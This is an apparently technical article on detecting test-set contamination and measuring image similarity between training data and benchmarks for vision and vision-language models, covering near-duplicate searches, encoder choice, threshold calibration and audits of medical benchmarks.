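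The largest overlap Radford and colleagues found, 21.5%, was in Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photograph was taken. Yet the copies seemed to add only 0.2 points to CLIP's accuracy. When Radford and colleagues read the captions of the copied photographs, many did not mention the location, so CLIP had often trained on a photograph without the answer to the test question.

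### When the test item is an image with a question

Every image in Country211 comes with the same question, but many benchmarks for vision-language models have different questions for different images, and some have several for the same image. A training set can therefore contain a benchmark image without the answer to the benchmark question. For example, a street photograph might be paired with "How many cars are there?" in the training set and with a question about the speed limit in the benchmark.

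Wiedmann and colleagues searched FineVision, an open training set of 24 million samples for vision-language models, for near-duplicates of images in 66 benchmarks. They compared only the images, using SSCD with a threshold of 0.95. The search flagged 1.02% of FineVision's images, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% in three older open datasets. When they removed the flagged images from each dataset and retrained a small model, its average score over 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others.

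These percentages make FineVision look cleaner than it is, because it is much larger than the other datasets. At 1.02%, about 176,000 of its 17.3 million images are flagged. The largest of the other three has 5.4 million images, so even at the highest rate of 3.05%, it would contain about 165,000 flagged images. The smaller score drop may be due more to how often the models saw the leaked images than to cleaner data. All the models apparently trained for the same number of steps, so they would have seen each image in a small dataset many more times than each image in FineVision.

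The score drops also can't be attributed to memorization alone, because an image-only search flags images paired with new questions, and removing those takes away legitimate training data. Wiedmann and colleagues say that a match doesn't prove contamination, and they released FineVision with the flagged images still in it. Anyone who trains on it and wants a clean test therefore has to remove them. Wiedmann and colleagues published the code and the SSCD embeddings of the benchmark images for this purpose.

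A count of near-duplicates can refer to training images or test images, and only a count of test images shows how much of a test score copies could affect. The Keye Team found 3,056 training samples in one open dataset that matched MMStar, which has only 1,500 items. The count can exceed the number of test items because several training samples can match the same test image. Wiedmann and colleagues also counted training images, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted test images.

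Matching on the text alone would be even less reliable than matching on the image alone. A question such as "What is the title of this chart?" can accompany thousands of unrelated charts. In May 2026 the DatologyAI team published a two-stage search that requires both the image and the text to match, in an appendix to *20/20 Vision Language Models*:

1. **Image.** The program computes embeddings with DINOv2, a general image encoder that learned from images without captions. It keeps a training item as a suspect if the cosine similarity to any benchmark image is at least 0.95.
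2. **Text.** For each suspect, it joins the question and answer of a benchmark item and splits them into overlapping runs of four words, called 4-grams. It then calculates the share of these that also occur in the training item's text. If the share is at least 0.8 for any benchmark item, the program removes the training item.

For example, suppose a benchmark item has the question "What is the title of this chart?" and the answer "Sales by region", which together have ten words and seven 4-grams. A training item with the same question but an unrelated answer contains four of the seven, a share of 0.57, so it stays in the training set. A training item with the same question and answer contains all seven. The denominator is the number of 4-grams in the benchmark item, so a long explanation around the copied answer in the training item doesn't lower the share.

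Short answers weaken the text stage. For benchmark items with fewer than ten words, the program uses runs of three words. If the answer in the example is "Sales", the item has six such runs, five of them from the question alone. A training item with the same question therefore matches a share of 0.83, which is enough for removal whatever its answer is. Only the image stage can then prevent the removal of other charts with the same question, and charts can look very similar.

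The procedure is also broader than the team's formal definition of contamination, which requires the image and the text to match the same benchmark item. The program compares a suspected example's text with the text of every benchmark item, including those with different images. The team did this partly because several questions can share one image, and they preferred some false matches to missed leaks.

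For benchmarks with no useful text to compare, such as those that ask a model to point to an object, the team compared only the images and raised the threshold to 0.995. Across 62 evaluations, they removed 0.19% of the training items. This is much lower than the shares in Wiedmann and colleagues' study, but the two studies differed in training data, benchmarks and encoders, and a joint match is stricter. The Keye Team also used a joint match for a later stage of training, with CLIP similarities above 0.98 for the image and 0.50 for the text.

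Matching the image and question together is the right test of whether a model could have memorized an answer. A claim about unfamiliar images requires matching the images alone, because the model has still trained on an image even if the test pairs it with a different question. ImageNet-Sketch has no separate questions, so matching the images is enough to find possible leaks.

### How much copies can add to a score

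The counts for ImageNet-Sketch allow a rough estimate of how much the copies raised CLIP's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of test images with copies, *a*<sub>dup</sub> the accuracy on those images and *a*<sub>all</sub> the accuracy on the whole test set. The accuracy on the remaining images is

$$a_{\text{clean}}=\frac{a_{\text{all}}-p\,a_{\text{dup}}}{1-p}$$

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report an accuracy of up to 69% on sketches with copies in the training data, and 48.61% on the whole test set for a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M, their deduplicated version of LAION-400M. With *p* = 0.0305, this gives

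$$a_{\text{clean}}=\frac{0.4861-0.0305\times 0.69}{0.9695}\approx 0.480$$

The copies therefore added about 0.6 points, measured as accuracy on all images minus accuracy on images without copies. Radford and colleagues used the same measure in 2021.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The figures belong together.** The number of copies comes from LAION-400M, while the 48.61% comes from a model trained on LAION-200M. This makes little difference, because the model trained on the full LAION-400M scored 49.39%, which also gives about 0.6 points.
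- **Without the copies, CLIP would have done as well on these sketches as on the rest.** If it would have got all of them wrong, the copies added 0.69 × 3.05, or about 2.1 points. If they are unusually easy sketches, the copies added less than 0.6. Images with copies can differ from the others in unexpected ways. In one video dataset, Radford and colleagues found that many of the supposed copies were plain black frames, on which CLIP did much worse than on the rest.
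- **The search found all the copies.** If it missed half of them and accuracy on the missed ones was also 69%, the copies added about 1.3 points.

All of these corrections are far too small to explain CLIP's effective robustness of more than 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Copies could account for it only if at least 35% of the sketches, or about 17,800, had a copy in the training data, which would mean the search missed more than ten such sketches for every one it found.

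Copies also slightly raised the ImageNet models' scores. The ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 77.21% on ImageNet-Val, where 2.67% of the images have copies in its training set. If it classified all of those correctly, its accuracy on the rest was about 76.6%, again 0.6 points lower.

However, the calculation covers only copies. A test sketch whose closest match in LAION falls just short of the threshold counts as clean, even if that match is another sketch of the same breed in the same pose. The 48% accuracy on "clean" sketches therefore still reflects what CLIP learned from the millions of other drawings in its training data. Measuring how similar those drawings are to the test images requires a graded score instead of a yes-or-no match.

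## Scoring graded similarity with nearest neighbours

The usual graded score for a test image is its nearest-neighbour similarity, which is its highest similarity to any training image. This score is simple to compute but easy to misread, because it depends on the encoder that produces the embeddings and on the number of training images.

### A score for each test image and one for each training image

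The maximum can run in either direction. For a test set *T* and a training set *D*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues define both:

$$s_{\text{test}}(t)=\max_{x\in D}s(t,x)\qquad\qquad s_{\text{train}}(x)=\max_{t\in T}s(t,x)$$

The score *s*<sub>test</sub> is the familiar one, while *s*<sub>train</sub> gives each training image its highest similarity to any test image. Suppose the test set has two sketches and the training set has three images, with these similarities:

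| Training image | Test sketch of a dog | Test sketch of a lighthouse | *s*<sub>train</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog sketch | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Cat sketch | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Dog photograph | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| *s*<sub>test</sub> | 0.90 | 0.45 | |

All three training images score at least 0.60, yet the lighthouse has no close match. High training scores can all come from the same few test images, so they don't mean that the training data cover the test set.

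Researchers use the test scores to check whether a model does better on images that resemble its training data, and to compare two training sets on the same test set. They use the training scores to choose which images to remove before retraining. To make a training set less like ImageNet-Sketch, for example, they would remove the images with the highest *s*<sub>train</sub>.

### Encoders and metrics

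Both formulas need a similarity function *s*, and researchers judge the candidates by how well they match people's judgements. In the usual test, people see a reference image and two others, and choose the one that looks more like the reference. A metric agrees with them if it gives that image the higher similarity, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The main candidates differ in what they learned from:

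- **LPIPS** learned from judgements about small distortions. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared images by the activations inside a neural network, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. LPIPS takes the difference between two images' activations at each position, weights it, and adds up the results over several layers. The weights come from a dataset called BAPPS, which has about 484,000 human judgements according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Its images are patches of 64 × 64 pixels.
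- **CLIP and SigLIP** learned from images with captions. SigLIP's training treats each image–text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, whereas CLIP's compares each pair with the others in the batch.
- **DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3** learned from images without captions or labels, which is called self-supervised learning. Training adjusts the network until different crops of the same picture produce similar outputs.
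- **DreamSim** combines encoders and adjusts them to human judgements. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, joined the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and then fine-tuned a small share of the weights.

The judgements for DreamSim come from a dataset called NIGHTS. Fu and colleagues used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets, each with a reference and two variants, and showed them to people in ten rounds. They dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed about it, and kept the 20,019 that had at least six unanimous votes. In training, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the reference to the rejected variant had to exceed the distance to the chosen one by at least 0.05. Otherwise the shortfall counted as an error:

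$$L=\max\big(0,\;0.05-(d_{\text{rejected}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (July 2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues published new comparisons that include Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a recent encoder for images and text, and TPIPS, their fine-tuned version of it. They also collected a dataset in which people choose the odd one out of three images, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

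| Agreement with people (%) | BAPPS | NIGHTS | New dataset, overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 68.4 | 76.4 | 53.9 |
| DreamSim | 68.3 | 96.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (8B) | 65.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| TPIPS | 67.3 | 94.0 | 66.5 |

DreamSim scored 96.2% partly because its training and test triplets came from the same generator and filter. NIGHTS is also easier than BAPPS because its human judgments are unanimous, whereas people often disagreed on BAPPS, so no metric could reach 100% there. Wang and colleagues add that some recent vision-language models had NIGHTS in their training data. On their new dataset, which neither LPIPS nor DreamSim trained on, DreamSim still scores 11 points higher than LPIPS.

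LPIPS is a poor choice for searching a web crawl. It compares images position by position, so it rates two pictures as very different if a dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. It also needs many thousands of numbers per image, whereas the other candidates produce one short embedding that is practical to store and search.

The choice among the other encoders is less clear. In 2023, Fu and colleagues found that DINO disagreed with people on about 10% of the NIGHTS triplets, which made it one of the best encoders that hadn't been fine-tuned. But *AlignFace* (2026) found that DINO was among the methods that agreed least with people on photographs of faces, while models trained on captions did relatively well. DreamSim did slightly better than LPIPS on the faces. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops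 of the same texture as closer than a crop and a generated imitation, and DreamSim did best.

NIGHTS also doesn't test whether a dog sketch looks more like a dog photograph or a cat sketch, which is the kind of comparison that matters most for sketches. Fu and colleagues generated all three images in a triplet from the same prompt, such as "An image of a dog", so people compared only images of the same subject. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) distinguishes these fine-grained judgements from coarse-grained ones, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. It reports that vision models' agreement with people is uniformly high on fine-grained judgements and lower on coarse-grained ones. A high NIGHTS score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder will rank images across subjects and styles as people would.

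### How an encoder weighs subject against style

A simple model shows how much this ranking can depend on the encoder. Suppose an embedding consists of a content vector *c* and a style vector *s*, both of length 1, and the encoder multiplies the style vector by a weight *w*. Suppose also that "dog" and "cat" are at right angles, as are "sketch" and "photograph". Every embedding (*c*, *ws*) then has a squared length of 1 + *w*². A dog sketch shares only its content with a dog photograph and only its style with a cat sketch, so

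$$\cos(\text{dog sketch},\text{dog photo})=\frac{1}{1+w^2}\qquad \cos(\text{dog sketch},\text{cat sketch})=\frac{w^2}{1+w^2}$$

With *w* = 0.5, the photograph scores 0.8 and the cat sketch 0.2. With *w* = 2, the scores are reversed. If the training set contains both images but no dog sketch, the nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.8 for both values of *w*, but the nearest neighbour changes from the photograph to the cat sketch. Researchers can't tell from the 0.8 alone whether the model had seen the subject or the style, so they should also look at the neighbours.

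Real content vectors overlap, since dogs look more like cats than like lighthouses. If the cosine between the "dog" and "cat" vectors is 0.6, the cat sketch scores (0.6 + *w*²)/(1 + *w*²). It scores higher than the photograph when *w* exceeds about 0.63, compared with 1 without overlap. The same encoder can therefore score a match in style above a match in subject for similar animals, but do the reverse for unrelated objects.

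Wang and colleagues report a small test that bears on how real encoders weigh the two. It uses 48 synthetic images, showing four objects on four backgrounds in three artistic styles. The score is mean average precision, which is high if the images that share the chosen property come first when a program ranks all the others by similarity:

| Encoder | Same object | Same style |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.4 | 13.1 |
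| SigLIP | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| DINOv2 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| DINOv3 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

Within each column, the DINO encoders do better on objects, and CLIP and SigLIP do better on style. The two columns can't be compared with each other, because 16 images share each style and only 12 share each object. The results suggest that CLIP has a larger *w* than DINOv2, but 48 images are too few to be sure. If it does, then for a test set such as ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP may find more sketches among the nearest neighbours, and DINOv2 more photographs of the right object.

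Other sources describe the encoders differently. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) calls DINOv2 strong on differences between categories, while *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes DINOv3 as capturing "visual structure and low-level patterns". The second paper also compared six image-editing methods by how closely their results matched the intended conditions. OpenAI's method ranked first with CLIP embeddings, but Alibaba's Qwen ranked first with DINOv3 embeddings.

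A more direct solution is to measure similarity in subject and style separately. Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements in which people picked the odd one out by a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time. DreamSim agreed with a person only 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, because their answers don't change with the aspect. TPIPS takes the aspect as a text prompt, and its version with searchable embeddings reached 64.1%. It scored 81.6 for objects and 81.4 for style on the 48 synthetic images.

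Each test sketch could then have two nearest-neighbour scores, one for subject and one for style. This would take considerable compute, because each aspect requires a new embedding of every training image. TPIPS also doesn't fully separate the aspects. When Wang and colleagues prompted it to compare only the number of objects, it still rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things.

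### Why larger training sets have closer neighbours

A maximum tends to grow with the number of items, even if the kind of items stays the same. Suppose each training image has a one in ten million chance of being similar enough to a test image to pass some threshold, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* images passes is

$$P(\text{match})=1-(1-10^{-7})^{n}$$

For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the chance of at least one match is about 12%. For 400 million images, the expected number of matches is 40, and the chance of having none is practically zero (about *e*<sup>−40</sup>). The larger set almost always has a match and the smaller one usually doesn't, even though both contain the same mix of images.

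Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. A model trained on 400 million images had the close match in its training data, so the plain maximum is the right measure of whether it had something similar to learn from. But the maximum can't show that web data contain a larger proportion of sketches than ImageNet. To test that, researchers can draw random subsets of 1.28 million images from the web data and compute the maximum in each. In the example, about 12% of these subsets would have a match, the same as for ImageNet.

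Another option is to score a test image by its *k*-th highest similarity to the training set (its *k*-th nearest neighbour) instead of its highest. This makes the score less dependent on a single odd match, such as a stray copy of the test image. The score still depends on dataset size, though, and a fixed *k* can make that dependence stronger. In the example, the 10th neighbour almost always passes the threshold in the set of 400 million and almost never does in ImageNet. To correct for size, *k* has to grow in proportion to the dataset, so the 10th neighbour among 1.28 million images corresponds to the 3,125th among 400 million.

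A density score instead measures how many training images lie close to the test image. The simplest version is the share that passes a threshold θ:

$$\rho_\theta(t,D)=\frac{\big|\{x\in D: s(t,x)\ge\theta\}\big|}{|D|}$$

In the example, this share averages one in ten million for both sets, regardless of size. It is very noisy for the smaller set, where it would be zero in 88% of cases, so it works better with a looser threshold. As with rare styles, researchers should report the count as well as the share.

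Mayilvahanan and colleagues' data show how far the two can diverge. They had removed from LAION-200M every image that was closer to a test sketch than ImageNet's closest image, so that neither training set had the closer neighbours. They then counted the training images that came within 90% of that limit. The LAION set still had 8,859,133 of them and ImageNet had 131,087, a ratio of about 68 to 1. For ImageNet-R the ratio was 61 to 1, and for the other four test sets it ranged from about 4 to 30. (The paper's text gives 5 to 20, which doesn't match its own counts.)

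The LAION set had more images near the limit for ImageNet-Sketch, but they made up less than 5% of the set, compared with about a tenth of ImageNet. Two training sets can therefore have the same nearest-neighbour similarities while one contains dozens of times as many fairly similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly affect CLIP's accuracy, but their counts don't test that.

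### Errors from approximate search

Graphics processors can compute all 19 trillion similarities between ImageNet-Sketch and LAION-400M exactly, but an index is faster and usually needs less memory. A common kind of index groups the training embeddings into clusters. For each test image, the program searches only the few clusters with the closest centers, so it sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour in a skipped cluster.

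If the program computes the final similarity from the full embeddings, missing the nearest neighbour can only make the score too low. The test image then looks less familiar than it is, which makes a claim of OOD generalization look stronger. Many indexes also compress embeddings to save memory, and similarities computed from these can be too high or too low. Using the index only to find candidates, then recomputing their similarities from the original embeddings, avoids this second error.

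If researchers search ImageNet exactly and LAION with an approximate index, misses lower only LAION's scores, which makes the gap between the two sets look smaller than it is. They can estimate the error by searching exactly for the neighbours of a few hundred random test images and reporting how often the index found the same ones. For a *k*-th-neighbour score, the index has to find all of the top *k*. If it misses one of the ten closest images, the image it reports as the tenth is the eleventh or later.

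The training scores are easier to get right. For each training image, the program searches only the test set, which has at most about 50,000 images here. An exact search of a set that small is fast, even if the program has to repeat it hundreds of millions of times.

### Accuracy rises with similarity

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether nearest-neighbour similarity predicts CLIP's accuracy. They computed each test image's similarity to LAION with CLIP ViT-B/16+, a model related to the one they were evaluating, then calculated accuracy within similarity bins 0.05 wide. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose from 35% at a similarity of 0.38 to 69% near 1.

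The correlations were also strong for the other ImageNet test sets and for two unrelated datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, from which CLIP classified people with glasses or hats as male or female. On Waterbirds, CLIP had to distinguish land birds from waterbirds on different backgrounds.

Curves like these need the number of images in each bin. For accuracy *a* on *n* independent images, the standard error is

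$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,500 images, but 8.7 points with 30. The bins people quote, at the ends of the curve, are often the smallest.

Even a precise curve doesn't show that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because the difficulty of the sketches could produce the same pattern. A clear sketch of a dog in a common pose is easy to recognize, and it probably also has many close neighbours on the web, because people often draw dogs that way. A confusing sketch from an unusual angle is hard to recognize and has few neighbours. Suppose any good model gets 70% of the clear sketches right and 35% of the confusing ones, whatever sketches it trained on. The curve would then rise from 35% to 70%, even though the neighbours made no difference. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both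 similarity and accuracy.

The subject of a sketch can also confound the comparison. A web crawl contains more sketches of common objects, but also more photographs of them, and the photographs alone may explain why CLIP recognizes those sketches better. Comparing sketches within the same class removes much of this problem.

Researchers can check for difficulty by plotting the accuracy of a second model that never trained on the web images, such as a ResNet trained on ImageNet, against the same similarities to LAION. If its accuracy also rises with similarity, LAION's images can't be the reason, and the sketches with close neighbours are probably easier. Only the additional rise for CLIP could then be an effect of its training data. This check is imperfect, since sketches that are hard for a ResNet may be easy for CLIP. Researchers could also measure difficulty by asking people to name the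 sketches.

### Removing near, far and random images

Removing training images and retraining the model avoids the problem of difficulty, because all the models take the same test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with the 199.8 million images of LAION-200M and removed 50, 100 or 150 million in three ways:

- **Near-pruning** removes the images with the highest *s*<sub>train</sub>, which are the most similar to the test set.
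- **Far-pruning** removes the images with the lowest *s*<sub>train</sub>.
- **Random pruning** ignores similarity and serves as a control for the smaller amount of data.

They trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each remaining set, and each run took several days on eight A100 GPUs. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val fell much faster with near-pruning than with random pruning, and changed comparatively little with far-pruning. When they kept only the 100 million images closest to ImageNet-Sketch, half the training data, accuracy on the sketches rose slightly, from 48.61% to 50.21%.

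At each size, the near-pruned and randomly pruned models were trained on the same number of images and tested on the same sketches, so neither the amount of data nor the difficulty of the sketches can explain the gap between them. The images that near-pruning removed must have been more useful for the test than average images.

The images removed by near-pruning may have been useful because they were better training images, for example sharper or more accurately captioned, rather than because they resembled ImageNet's test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with two datasets that look nothing like ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). If near-pruning had removed images that were good for every task, accuracy on the digits should have fallen too. Instead, in several cases, near-pruning raised accuracy on the digits and far-pruning lowered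 it.

This counts against the idea that the removed images were better for everything, but the reversal appeared only in several cases. The control also can't rule out a narrower advantage. Pictures with one clear object and a caption naming it would help a model recognize objects in any style, but might not help it read digits.

Comparing the ImageNet test sets with each other gives better evidence for similarity. Near-pruning by similarity to ImageNet-Sketch reduced accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R more than near-pruning by similarity to ImageNet-Val. On ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, near-pruning by similarity to ImageNet-Val reduced accuracy more. All of these test sets show ImageNet's classes, so a general advantage for recognizing objects wouldn't easily explain why the drop in accuracy depended on the images' style.

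Each kind of near-pruning still lowered accuracy on all six ImageNet test sets. This isn't surprising, since even the smallest cut removed a quarter of the training data, probably including many ordinary photographs of ImageNet's classes. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP depends on training images broadly similar to the test set, but the cuts are too large to isolate the effect of the few million closest images.

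## Calibrating a similarity score

Mayilvahanan and colleagues only had to rank training images by similarity to choose which to remove, so it didn't matter whether the top score was 0.9 or 0.6. A claim that a test set is unlike the training data depends on the actual scores, which are hard to interpret. In an audit of face photographs, most matches with a cosine similarity above 0.52 showed the same person, excluding those reviewers couldn't judge. In an audit of medical scans, the matches all scored above 0.98, but at least 19 out of 20 showed different patients. Researchers can't interpret a score of 0.9 until they compare it with the scores of known cases.

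### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compares six text encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the same pairs, depending on the encoder.

The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so their scores differed mostly in scale. Tacheny corrected this by fitting an increasing curve for each encoder that maps its cosines to human ratings. Before the correction, people had rated between 29% and 73% of the pairs scoring above 0.8 at 0.8 or higher, depending on the encoder. After the correction, the range was 79% to 86%. But the corrected scores were too low on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so a calibrated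 score depends on the reference data as well as the encoder.

Thresholds for images vary too. *DataComp* (2023) used 0.604 with a copy-detection network, while Wiedmann and colleagues used 0.95 with SSCD. *Pixelis* (2026) used 0.93 with general encoders such as CLIP and DINO.

A threshold can fail on a new type of image even when the method stays the same. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan datasets, tried a 64-bit perceptual hash, counting two images as duplicates if at most five bits differed. This common setting flagged 93% of the test images in a control set of chest X-rays, which all have roughly the same layout.

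The audit used a correlation score instead. In one brain-scan dataset, 460 test images had a match above 0.98, and 432 of those had a match above 0.995. The count barely changed because the copies formed a separate group near 1. A plot of the score of each test image's best match, next to the same plot for a control set, shows whether such a group exists.

### Setting a threshold from the training data

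Researchers can set a threshold by measuring how close the best match usually is when there is no copy. The scores from such cases form a null distribution. The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Draw the null distribution.** Pick a few thousand random training items. For each item *x<sub>i</sub>*, leave the item itself out of the search and record its highest similarity to the rest of the training set *D*:

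$$m_i=\max_{x\in D,\;x\ne x_i}s(x_i,x)$$

2. **Set the threshold at a stated quantile.** At the 1% level, the threshold is the similarity that only 1% of the null scores exceed.
3. **Run controls.** Search for matches to images that should have no copies in the training data. Some should be of the same kind as the test images (in-domain) and others of a very different kind (out-of-domain).
4. **Repeat with a second encoder**, which needs its own null distribution and threshold.
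5. **Look at the flagged pairs.**

The null distribution also helps interpret scores below the threshold. If its median is 0.9, a test image that scores 0.9 is about as close to the training data as a typical training image is to the others. If almost no null score reaches 0.9, the test image is unusually close.

Null scores have to come from best matches, because the highest of many scores is much higher than a typical one. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people in face-recognition tests also appear in the training data. With one encoder, two different people typically had a similarity of about 0.001, but the median best match among two million people was 0.305. With another, the median best match was 0.396.

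The larger the test set, the more extreme the quantile should be. At the 1% level, about 509 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 images would exceed the threshold by chance, a third as many as the 1,553 with near-duplicates in LAION-400M. At the 0.01% level, only about five would. Estimating this quantile takes a null sample of perhaps 100,000 items, so that about ten lie above it. Researchers should also remove duplicates from the training data before building the null distribution, because real copies in it would raise the threshold and hide copies of test images.

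A null distribution controls false alarms but doesn't show how many copies a search misses. Researchers can estimate that by planting copies. *DataComp* altered about 140,000 images from its evaluation sets by compression, flipping, rotation, stretching or removing color, then checked whether its detectors still matched them.

### When the stated error rate is wrong

Dai and colleagues applied this procedure to IJB-C, a face-recognition test set, and WebFace42M, a training set of about two million people. They used 4,000 null scores and the 0.1% level, which gave a threshold of 0.521. Only four null scores lie above that threshold, so the true error rate could easily be 0.05% or 0.2%. They flagged 510 of IJB-C's 3,567 people (14.3%) as present in the training data.

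At an error rate of 0.1%, about four of these flags should be false. Reviewers looked at 100 flagged people without seeing the similarity scores. They could judge 58, of whom 40 were real matches. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, Dai and colleagues estimated that 69.2% of all flags were correct, which leaves about 157 false ones.

Part of the reason is that the program took the best match of up to eight photographs for each person in IJB-C, but each null score came from a single photograph. With eight independent tries, an error rate of 0.1% per try rises to about 0.8%, or 29 false flags. The remaining false flags probably reflect other differences between the test and training photographs.

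Most of the 42 cases that reviewers couldn't judge involved blank or badly blurred training images. Such images can be hubs, the nearest neighbours of many unrelated items. Thirty training images accounted for 184 of the 510 flags. Dai and colleagues left out the unjudgeable cases and estimated that 9.9% of IJB-C's people are in the training data. But a match to a blank image isn't evidence that the person is in the training data. Counting the unjudgeable cases as unconfirmed lowers the share of correct flags to about 51% and the estimated overlap to about 7.2%.

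A mixed training set causes a similar problem. Suppose 5% of a collection are chest X-rays, and 20% of those have a very close neighbour that isn't a copy, while no other image does. Across the collection, 1% of images have such a neighbour, so a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct on average, but the rate for a test set of chest X-rays would be 20%. The null sample should therefore contain the same kind of images as the test set.

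### An audit of medical benchmarks

Xu, Wu and Ryu's *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (June 2026) reports an audit that included all five steps. They studied benchmarks that ask questions about medical images, including VQA-RAD and SLAKE-En, the English part of a bilingual benchmark. They didn't have the models' full training data, so they searched a proxy corpus of 1.85 million figures from open medical articles.

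For the null distribution, they took 5,000 of these figures and found each one's nearest neighbour among the rest. They did this with two SigLIP encoders, a smaller one called B-16 and a larger one called SO400M. At the 1% level, the thresholds were cosine distances of 0.0180 for B-16 and 0.0154 for SO400M, which correspond to similarities of 0.982 and 0.985. The searches flagged the following:

| Test set | Flagged with B-16 | Flagged with SO400M |
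|---|---|---|
| SLAKE-En | 19 of 96 images (19.8%) | 4 of 96 images (4.2%) |
| VQA-RAD | 22 of 451 questions (4.9%) | 4 of 451 questions (0.9%) |
| Paintings | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Everyday photographs | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |

SLAKE-En's test set has 1,061 questions but only 96 images, according to *Structure Causal Models and LLMs Integration in Medical Visual Question Answering* (2025), so its percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 13% to 29% for B-16 and from 2% to 10% for SO400M. The two encoders flagged 20 distinct images in total, but only three were flagged by both.

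VQA-RAD has only 315 images, so the 451 must be questions, and the four flagged with SO400M could all be about the same image. Xu and colleagues compare SLAKE-En's 19.8% with a rate of at most 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but these figures come from different encoders. With the same encoder, SLAKE-En's rate is four to five times as high as VQA-RAD's.

VQA-RAD served as the in-domain control because its images come from another source, the online database MedPix. It is an imperfect match for SLAKE-En because about a third of its images are head scans, according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), whereas all the flagged SLAKE-En images are chest X-rays or CT slices of the chest or abdomen. Comparing only the chest X-rays from each dataset would be fairer.

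The out-of-domain controls are a much easier test. With B-16, the closest painting was eight times the threshold distance from the medical figures, and the closest photograph was almost four times that distance. The detector doesn't flag arbitrary pictures, but these controls give little evidence of how often it confuses two chest X-rays.

Xu and colleagues then inspected all 20 flagged SLAKE-En images next to their matches. Every pair showed the same type of scan from the same view. Nineteen pairs showed different patients, and the other was a possible duplicate. The reviewers weren't radiologists working from source records, so they call these judgments provisional. Two of the medical figures were each the nearest neighbour of two different SLAKE-En images, which also suggests that the matches share a common type of image rather than being copies.

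The flagged images also gave the models no clear advantage. Xu and colleagues compared the probability that four models assigned to the correct answers on 247 questions about flagged images and 814 other questions. Two models did slightly better on the flagged images and two did slightly worse. With so few distinct images, the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

The audit therefore provides little evidence that models could have memorized SLAKE-En's images from these articles. It does weaken a claim that the images are unfamiliar, since some have very similar neighbours in a collection that many medical models probably trained on.

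Xu and colleagues recommend VQA-RAD as the safer benchmark, but their image search covers only the article figures. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports leakage in VQA-RAD's official train–test split and uses a different split. A model fine-tuned on the official training set could have an unfair advantage even if none of the test images appeared in the articles.

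Manual review can also come before any threshold is set. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler had a person inspect the nearest neighbours of the CIFAR test images, because a distance threshold alone would have produced too many false matches. The annotator could see the distance between the images, which might have influenced close decisions. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the distance. Reviewers should also see some pairs that just missed the threshold, since checking only flagged pairs can't reveal copies that the threshold missed.

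### Detectors that failed with an outside baseline

Xu and colleagues also checked the models' answer probabilities for signs of training on the benchmarks. Two of their membership-inference methods compare models with each other, and both failed when the researchers added an outside model.

- **Unusually easy examples.** Min-K%++ scores how predictable the least predictable words of an answer are to a model. The detector subtracts the median score of the other models and flags a model if the difference exceeds 100 on more than 5% of examples.
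- **Shared easy examples.** This detector takes the 25 examples with the highest Min-K%++ scores for each model and checks whether two models have many in common.

On SLAKE-En, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each exceeded the limit on about 24% of examples. BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, exceeded it on 19.8%. All three models had the same top 25 examples. Before the researchers added BLIP-2 to the comparison, the other two models appeared to have trained on the benchmark.

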